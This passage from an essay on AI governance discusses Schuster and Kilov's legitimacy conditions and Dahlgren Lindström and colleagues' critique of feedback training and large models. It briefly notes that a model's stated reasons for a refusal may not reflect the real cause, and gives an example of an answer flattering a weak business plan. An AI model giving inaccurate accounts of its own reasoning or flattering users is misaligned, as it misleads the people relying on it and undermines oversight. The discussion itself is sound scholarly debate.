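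Schuster and Kilov consider a democratic decision-making procedure legitimate only if everyone affected has some good reason to accept it. They call this a low bar because people may have stronger reasons to reject the procedure, but one reasonable objector can still defeat it. Many ordinary institutions might fail this test too. Their own proposal is less demanding. People generally accept decisions by unelected public health officials because elected bodies oversee them indirectly and because the officials can give reasons that others may challenge. Schuster and Kilov want AI systems to meet the same two conditions.

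Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues raise a difficulty for the second condition: a model's explanation of a refusal may not reflect what caused it. An official's stated reasons may also be insincere, but people can question the official and examine the records. For the painkiller question, it would be safer for the company to publish its rule, reasons and refusal rates, and to answer for them itself. A health regulator could then review the policy without relying on the model's explanations.

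Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues want developers to design institutions and procedures together with the technology. They don't deny that feedback training has improved models, and they welcome a technical change in which raters experience the simulated consequences of an answer before judging it. For example, a rater might give a lower score to an answer that praises a weak business plan after seeing the business fail in the simulation.

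They go further and call on the field to stop building very large general-purpose models in favor of smaller ones with limited purposes. A limited purpose would make some conflicts easier to handle, since a pharmacy's assistant could be built for customers with prescriptions. But the pharmacy would still have to decide what the assistant should tell a customer who seemed desperate. The case for smaller models therefore has to rest mainly on other grounds, such as whether people can test them more thoroughly, which is largely a technical question.
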